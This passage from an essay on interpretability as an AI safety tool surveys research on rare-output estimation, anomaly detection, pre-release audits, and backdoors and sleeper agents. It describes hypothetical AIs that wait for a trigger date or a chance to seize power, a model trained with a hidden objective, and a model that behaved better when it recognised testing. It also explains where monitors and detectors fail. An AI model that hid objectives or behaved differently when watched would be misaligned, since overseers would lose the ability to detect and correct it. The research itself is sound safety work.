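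Value probing uses the same variable but takes less computation. Huang and colleagues train a simple classifier to predict the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", from the activations on verified prompts. On a new prompt, they use the classifier's confidence as the score. The confidence may be low if the activations fall between those typical of the two values, or far from both.

They tested both methods on five tasks and changed the prompts for each task in two ways:

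| Task | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the right name | Chinese names | New wording |
| Say whether a price is within a range | Different currency | Typing errors |
| Name the country a city is in | Prompt in another language | Examples all from one country |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | "Alfa, Bravo" instead of "A, B" | An extra option that reads "The correct answer is A" |
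| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | Longer passages | New wording |

Counterfactual simulation gave the best results on eight of the ten changes. The table compares it with two other methods on three of those changes. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own answer. The other is an ordinary probe, a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt. The scores are again AUROC, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

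| Change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

On familiar prices, the ordinary probe scored 0.955, higher than counterfactual simulation's 0.907. When the currency symbol changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627. It had evidently learned something that correlates with right answers only on the familiar prompts, and testing it on more of those prompts would not have revealed this. Value probing was less consistent, scoring 0.777 on the new currency and only 0.611 on the Chinese names.

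The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence depends on how much the change in inputs disturbs the model. In the city task, Huang and colleagues varied the country that the examples came from. With examples from Vietnam, the model was still 89% accurate, and its confidence and counterfactual simulation scored about the same (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and confidence scored only 0.739, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

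*Tri-Info* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that control robots. On familiar tasks, a failure detector scored about the same with or without the model's internals, between 0.876 and 0.897. On unfamiliar tasks, it scored 0.865 with the internals and 0.794 with only the robot's movements and joint readings.

Counterfactual simulation can't predict which prompts the model will get wrong before the model runs on them, because it needs the activations that each new prompt produces. It also requires the task to stay the same, and Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that don't alter the method for finding the right answer. With Chinese names, for example, the model still has to choose between a first and a second name. If a user asks for a poem instead, the variable has no meaning and there is nothing to paste. Anomaly detectors look for unusual activations of any kind, so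 they don't need the task to stay the same.

It is also difficult to know what the pasted variable should produce. In the name task, researchers can work this out from the prompt, but then they already know the right answer and could just compare it with the model's. They can also infer it from the model's answer, but then a clear mistake might pass the check. If the variable clearly encoded the wrong position and the model answered accordingly, pasting it would change the model's answers to the verified prompts just as expected. The method would be most useful on tasks where the right answer is unknown and the model's mistakes usually come from a variable that doesn't clearly encode any one value.

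### Does a good prediction need a faithful explanation?

An explanation is causally faithful if the parts it describes produce the behaviour. Li and colleagues argue that a prediction doesn't need a causally faithful explanation. They compare their forecasts with genetics studies that link red hair to tolerance of painkillers. Such a link can be useful even though hair colour doesn't affect how the painkiller works. Huang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that only features the model uses to reach its answer can reliably predict its behaviour.

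The sign-matching heads are a counterexample to the stronger claim, because they predict the nesting rule across many networks while working against it. Presumably the training that produces the rule also tends to produce the heads. But this sort of evidence comes from a population of similar networks, and it became weaker when the depth and weight decay were unfamiliar. A company with one very large model does not have 150 others like it whose behaviour on the new inputs is already known.

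Within a single model, the evidence suggests that causal features predict behaviour on unseen inputs better than other features do. On the prompts with Chinese names, Huang and colleagues trained the same type of probe on different parts of the activations. The probe scored 0.806 on the part that holds the position variable, 0.607 on activations at the end of the prompt, and 0.541 on activations that play no part in the known mechanism.

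However, a representation's causal role is not enough to make it a good predictor. Huang and colleagues also found representations in early layers that strongly affect the answer but poorly predict whether it is right, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. In the bracket networks, the effect of an ablation on familiar strings was a poor guide to its effect on new ones, so even a correct causal finding may not hold on unseen inputs.

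Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that an explanation should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors, and a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form in Spanish. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit that data equally well, but only the first would mean that the model infers gender from a job. Ablating the neuron on the training sentences can't show which description is right, but the two lead to different predictions for a sentence about a female doctor.

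Lee and colleagues rate attention-based explanations as failing all three requirements. That seems too harsh on prediction, given how well attention patterns predict the nesting rule, but it is reasonable when a researcher has no other models to compare with. The researcher then has to reason from what the model's parts do. In the counting study, for example, knowing that certain heads measure from the last line break let researchers ask what else those heads might attend to.

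A record of similar models can also mislead when someone has planted a backdoor. Attention patterns predicted how the bracket networks behaved on unseen inputs because ordinary training produces some combinations of attention pattern and behaviour much more often than others. Someone who plants a backdoor deliberately creates a combination that ordinary training would rarely produce.

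## Can interpretability find or bound rare and dangerous behaviour?

If a backdoor's trigger is rare, testers are unlikely to find it, and other models offer little guidance about what the backdoor does. Harmful behaviour that nobody planted can be just as hard to find, because ordinary training can also leave mechanisms that only unfamiliar inputs reveal, such as the first-bracket shortcut. Researchers hope to use a model's internals to estimate how often such behaviour occurs, detect it as it happens, or find it before release.

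### What passing every test rules out

If one input in a million makes a model do something dangerous, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of including such an input, but a billion uses will include about 1,000.

A model that passes 10,000 tests could still fail many times in wide use. If its failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 passes, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the model would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses.

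| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

These figures assume that users' inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Attackers search for inputs that cause failures, so the failure rate on random inputs is a poor predictor of how often they will succeed.

A circuit found on the same 10,000 prompts will probably leave out any component that responds only to the trigger, so it can miss the same behaviour that testing misses. A high faithfulness score on these prompts doesn't lower the limit of 3 in 10,000, because it adds no evidence about other inputs. To do better than testing, a method needs information from another source, such as the model's weights or an assumption about how its activations vary.

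### Estimating a probability too small to measure

Wu and Hilton, of the theoretical AI safety group Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned this into a problem with measurable answers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given property on a precisely defined distribution of inputs, even when the property is too rare to show up in a random sample.

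They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, common English words in random order, and fragments of Python code. The rare event was that the model gave a particular token the highest score. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They then chose tokens that scored highest between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so a plain random sample would usually contain no examples of the event.

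One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the input's probability under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the new one, each success counts as p(x)/q(x). Suppose a single input causes the event, and its probability is one in a million under the original distribution and one in ten under the new one. In 1,000 draws it will come up about 100 times, and each time counts as 0.00001. The estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million, which matches the original probability.

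Wu and Hilton chose the new distribution by measuring how much each possible token change would raise the score of the target token. One version treated each position in the text separately and did better on the smaller models. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, which allowed for combinations of tokens, and did better on the larger models.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from the activations, without looking for an input that causes the event. The better of the two versions splits each input's final activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real sets of activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Finally, it counts how many of these would produce the target token.

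For example, suppose the token wins only when both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme on one input in 1,000. If the parts are independent, both are extreme on one input in a million. The sample will probably contain no such input, but it will contain about 66 inputs where the first part is extreme and 66 where the second is. Pairing every first part in the sample with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations. The token wins in 66 × 66 = 4,356 of them, or about one in a million.

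The estimate fails if the parts are not independent. Suppose a hidden trigger makes both parts extreme at once on one input in 100,000. The sample has about an even chance of missing the trigger, and if it does, the estimate stays at one in a million, which is about ten times too low. A backdoor could easily work like this, because its trigger may produce a combination of activations that ordinary inputs never produce.

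In the experiments, importance sampling gave the best estimates. Activation extrapolation came second, though its simpler version was barely better than plain random sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that don't need to find an example. They compare the problem to SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input giving a chosen output, but we can still estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

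Developers could also make a model safer by training it to lower the estimate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad examples and training on them, which developers already do. A method that needed no examples could reduce the risk of failures that nobody had found.

### Too high or too low

Whether one estimate is better than another depends on which errors matter. Wu and Hilton scored estimates with the formula

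loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is now the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling often gives zero because it finds no examples. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

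Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in real use. Their own scoring rule stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

They also tried a new estimation method, which breaks a very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a large set of artificial activations drawn from a statistical model of the real ones. It scores each by how close the target token comes to ranking first, discards those below a threshold, copies the rest, and makes small random changes to the copies. Then it raises the threshold and repeats until the target token ranks first. If a tenth of the set survives each of nine rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

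On the same models and inputs as before, the methods made different kinds of error:

| Method | Usual error for the rarest tokens |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Often an estimate of zero |
| Recombining activations | Too high |
| Raising the threshold in rounds | Closer to the truth overall, but more scattered |

When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the new method was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about level with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination beat the new method. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might therefore prefer recombination, but a method that only usually overestimates does not provide an upper bound. Parulekar and Liu say that their own estimates are not certified bounds.

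Unlike a certified region, which covers every input in it, these estimates depend on a statistical model of the activations, and that model may be wrong. The new method can count activations that no text would produce and give too little weight to some that real text does produce. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates, mostly on hexadecimal strings, to a poor match between real activations and the statistical model. The "true" probabilities are also uncertain for events this rare, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of about 48%.

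### A probability under which distribution?

Both studies sample each input token independently, apart from a few fixed tokens in some of the distributions, whereas the tokens in real text depend on one another. Both also count a single output token as the event, while dangerous behaviour usually involves a long answer or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one token could block it. Neither study used a model with more than four layers.

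Better methods might remove those restrictions, but any estimate would still apply only to the specified input distribution. Suppose a backdoor responds to a phrase of five tokens, each with a probability of one in 1,000. If tokens are independent, the phrase has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ at any place in the text. A correct estimate would therefore be tiny, even though an attacker who knows the phrase could trigger the backdoor every time.

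Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that the model might receive in use. Any nonzero estimate of the probability of catastrophe would then be a reason to investigate. The estimator would have to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ or much less from zero, but the experiments stopped at 10⁻⁹. A very wide distribution also consists mostly of nonsense, which might make a harmless model produce something that looks dangerous. The definition of a catastrophe would therefore have to be strict enough that a model could not meet it by accident.

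Some newer work has moved closer to real use by asking a narrower question. In a 2026 study described by Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt across many generated answers. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then use importance sampling to correct the estimate for that change. The study deals with complete answers, but each estimate covers only one prompt.

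ARC wants to avoid relying on samples of a model's behaviour altogether. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by one of its researchers, gives a rough rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. It illustrates the rule with the question of whether, among the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), those with an even number of prime factors are more common than those with an odd number.

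Suppose someone checks 100 of these numbers and finds 60 even cases and 40 odd ones. Sampling would give an estimate of about 60% even cases among all the numbers. The kind of estimate ARC wants starts from the presumption that the two cases are equally common and that one number's result is no evidence about another's. The 100 results then change the estimate only for the numbers checked, so the estimate for the whole range stays almost exactly at 50%. Either presumption could be wrong, and according to the post, such an estimate can be terrible. ARC hopes that whenever it fails, there is a structural reason that researchers can find and add to the calculation.

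ARC's researchers can already estimate the average outputs of wide networks with random weights more efficiently than by sampling. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure, and the researchers say they do not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem involving such networks. They also acknowledge that the distribution of real inputs has to come from data, since analysing a model's weights cannot reveal, for example, how often people ask for help with homework.

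### Noticing an unusual reason

Instead of estimating how often a model will fail, a developer could try to notice the failure when it happens. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from 2022, proposed doing this by checking whether the model produced its output for the usual reason. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

The post's main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the trusted examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. If a thief replaced it with a fake between two frames of video, the model would predict the same picture, but for a different reason.

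Let f(x) be a number calculated from the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted inputs. For a new input x*, we want to know how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation among trusted inputs. If much of it comes from something else, the output is a mechanistic anomaly. An ordinary-looking input can produce an anomaly, and an odd one may not, because the definition depends on how the model handles the input rather than on how the input looks.

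This requires an explanation of how the model behaves on trusted inputs, but not of what it might do elsewhere. An input-specific explanation could therefore be useful, because a detector could raise an alarm when the explanation stops holding. In the two-unit network from earlier, the output equals x1 on the studied inputs because the second unit outputs 0. At x2 = 7 that unit outputs 2, so the detector could raise an alarm without anyone knowing whether the unit's weight is 10, 0 or −10. The alarm would be false if the weight were 0, because the output would still equal x1.

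This works only if the explanation includes the second unit, which an ordinary circuit would leave out. The explanation needs to be more like a relevant slice, which keeps a test such as "if n is 3" even when n has not been 3 on any run.

Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, discussed a more sinister version in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. In this version, an AI checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then turns against its users. If its training covers only the first 40 days, the check always gives the same result. A proper explanation of the good behaviour would have to include this fact, because it is the reason the harmful part of the program never ran. On day 50 the result changes, and the detector can raise an alarm before anyone knows what the AI is about to do.

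ARC expects that recognising an attack when it arrives will be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing the trigger. But watching for the change gives a warning only when the dangerous input arrives, which may be too late if the model's first harmful action is serious.

### False alarms

A detector that flags every new value can also raise false alarms. A model trained entirely before 2024 has never seen a date in 2024, so the detector will flag every prompt on January 1, 2024.

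Xu thinks false alarms are manageable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. The chance that a particular check gives the same result on a million trusted examples and then a different one on the next input is at most about one in a million. But a large model has many things to check. With 10,000 checks, the chance that at least one gives a new result on the next input could be as high as 1%, which is far too high for a system with millions of users. More trusted examples would lower this figure.

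It's harder to decide what counts as the same mechanism when the inputs really are new. Xu would not want an alarm when a model uses the same method as before to add larger numbers than it has seen. Filan asks about an AI in the Russian military command that faces a coup for the first time and has to think about something new to respond sensibly. A broad definition of "the usual reason" could include the AI's general principles of reasoning, so its response would not raise an alarm. But that definition would also miss the case that matters most, in which an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to seize power finally does so. A narrow definition would raise alarms all the time. ARC has no definition that avoids both problems.

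*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner". According to the post, nobody has turned the hope into a precise mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it.

### Anomaly detectors in practice

Without waiting for a definition, experimenters use simple statistics to measure how far a model's activations are from those on trusted inputs. This leaves out the explanation that ARC had in mind, but it makes the idea testable.

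Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to behave differently depending on a name in the prompt. Each model was trained to answer as well as it could when the name came from one group, which included Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it came from another, which included Bob. Anomaly detectors learned what was normal from trusted examples, which were easy questions with four of the names in Alice's group. They were then tested on whether they could pick out the cases with names from Bob's group among harder questions, using names that had not appeared in the trusted examples.

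The earlier experiments used only the names "Alice" and "Bob", and a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. EleutherAI, the research group that ran both sets of experiments, realised that a detector could do well just by identifying the name. Adding more names made the task harder on most subjects.

With more names, the results varied enormously. The table gives the average score over all the detectors, with the best score in brackets:

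| Subject | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Population of cities | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

The scores in brackets somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because Johnston and colleagues could identify the best detector only after seeing the results. Some of the low scores for Llama on other subjects arose because the model never learned the odd behaviour there, so there was nothing to detect. But Llama did learn it for population and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly.

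The city questions also had an unintended difficulty, because with Alice-like names the right answer was always "true" for easy questions and always "false" for hard ones. Mistral's activations still separated normal from odd behaviour, but Llama's did not. A developer who had tested a detector only on Mistral would not have discovered the problem on Llama.

Using several detectors helped less than one might hope, because most of those that relied on activations did well or badly on the same tasks. The scores of some pairs had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. Detectors based on estimated ablation effects were less similar, but combining them with the others did not improve the results.

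Success with one planted behaviour is also weak evidence of success with another. Johnston and colleagues tried a probe modelled on one that Anthropic researchers had used to catch "sleeper agents", which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. They trained theirs to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. It scored only 0.64 on Mistral, much worse than the original did on sleeper agents.

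Even a detector that scores well may raise mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of dangerous cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. If one case in a million is dangerous, a million cases will produce about 10,000 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so only about one alarm in 11,000 is real. Anomalies were not rare in the experiments, so the scores don't show how well the detectors would work when they are. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful where little is at stake, but that both the detectors and the tests need to improve before anyone relies on them where the stakes are higher.

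### Searching a model before release

Before a model is released, auditors try to find hidden behaviour without waiting for a trigger to occur. They can usually confirm a finding by showing that the model behaves that way, but if they find nothing, the behaviour may be absent or they may have missed it.

Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that had been deliberately trained into a language model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed a reward model, a separate system that scores answers during training, would rate highly. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using interpretability, behavioural tests and searches through the training data. The fourth, which could not examine the model's internals or training data, did not.

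This is good evidence that auditors can sometimes uncover an objective they haven't been told about. It doesn't show how much interpretability contributed on its own, because the successful teams also had the training data. It also doesn't show that audits find three quarters of hidden objectives, because all four teams examined the same model.

If we knew an audit's success rate, we could work out how reassuring it is to find nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the audit finds such objectives 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The chance that the model has one and the audit misses it is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and the chance that it has none is 0.9. A clean audit therefore lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to 0.025 / 0.925, or about 2.7%, which is useful but far from proof that there is none. However, auditors can measure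 their success rate only on objectives that someone has planted, and objectives that arise by themselves may be easier or harder to find.

Interpretability can also help check whether behavioural tests are misleading. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model often recognised when it was being tested. Its researchers identified internal representations linked to this recognition and suppressed them by steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations or subtracts one. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites this work as a case where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

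The experiment suggests that ordinary tests made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. The experiment could not establish how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it, because steering may have other effects and the researchers could suppress only the representations they had found. In November 2026 Anthropic said that a newer model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

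### Showing that something is absent

To show that a model has no hidden mechanism of a certain kind, auditors would have to account for everything in it that might contain one. Some researchers once hoped to list all of a model's features and check that none was dangerous. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is fairly pessimistic about this approach in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* and thinks it would need to meet a standard of about 99.9%.

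The standard has to be so high because the small part an explanation misses can matter a great deal. Most of a language model's measured performance comes from simple things such as grammar and common phrases. One participant in the dialogue roughly estimates that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance could leave out everything that makes it better than GPT-3.5. If dangerous behaviour depends on a model's most advanced abilities, all of it could be in the missing 2%. By comparison, for a single attention head in GPT-2 small, a specific version of one of the best explanations accounted for 30–40% of what the head does, and a looser version accounted for 77%.

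Someone who plants a behaviour can make it even harder to find, and some planted behaviours can in principle escape detection by any efficient inspection of the finished model. ARC proposes watching the model during training and recording each new structure as it forms. This may help a company that trains its own models, but not an outside auditor who receives only the final weights.

### Assurance or one more layer?

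Researchers disagree about how much of this will change as interpretability improves. Developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes that if they could look inside a model, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". That would be a guarantee about inputs nobody has tried, like the one a static slice gives.

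In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the aim of fully understanding neural networks, while accepting that it may be impossible. Gao compares testing a model from outside to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time, and interpretability to using a debugger, which quickly reveals wrong assumptions the programmer did not know they were making. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. This matters because future AI systems may differ greatly from those on which researchers developed the method.

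Gao's evidence is that circuits are becoming simpler and the tests stricter. Gao and colleagues have trained new models with far fewer connections. In these models, half a dozen neurons and attention channels (small parts of a head) can explain a behaviour about as complex as the one that took 26 whole heads in the Mary and John circuit. When they ablate everything outside the circuit, they use averages over all the training text instead of over the task's own prompts. This makes the test harder because it removes information that all the task's prompts share. But the test still measures performance on the task, so it can miss a component that matters only for some other input. Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest available tests.

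A reply to Gao's post raises the problem of absence again. Answering a question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it would change the answer. The reply's author used to hope that good but imperfect arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because some components take over when others fail and some heads work against the right answer, both of which happen in the Mary and John circuit.

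Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubts that any current line of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable ways to check that a superintelligent system is safe. Nanda still supports work on interpretability as one of several layers of defence, alongside testing models from outside, reading their written reasoning, and setting traps to see whether they misbehave when it looks as if they won't be caught. Later that year, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards methods whose usefulness it can measure on practical tasks.

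In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggests that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part, without having to show that nothing is hiding in the rest. Another objects that the understood part may consist of many small rules that each make sense alone, and that nobody knows what they might do in combination. The failed unions of circuits and slices are simple examples of this problem.

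Several checks can be much safer than one, but only if they fail in different cases. Three checks that each miss 10% of dangerous behaviours will together miss only one in 1,000 if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they all miss the same ones. The anomaly detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried tended to fail on the same tasks, so several methods that all read a model's activations may be little better than one. Interpretability adds most when its mistakes differ from those of behavioural tests, as in the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where steering revealed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. A circuit that researchers find and check on the same prompts as the behavioural tests is much less likely to add anything.

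Nanda's argument is stronger for today's large models, because no method can yet rule out a hidden mechanism in one of them, and the estimates of rare events come from models with at most four layers. These results don't refute Gao's case, which is about what research might achieve. The two also disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest, since Gao doesn't claim that interpretability can provide assurance now and Nanda doesn't claim that anything else can. *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes a later interview in which Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceiving people, and adds, "I also don't think anything else is going to be able to provide it."
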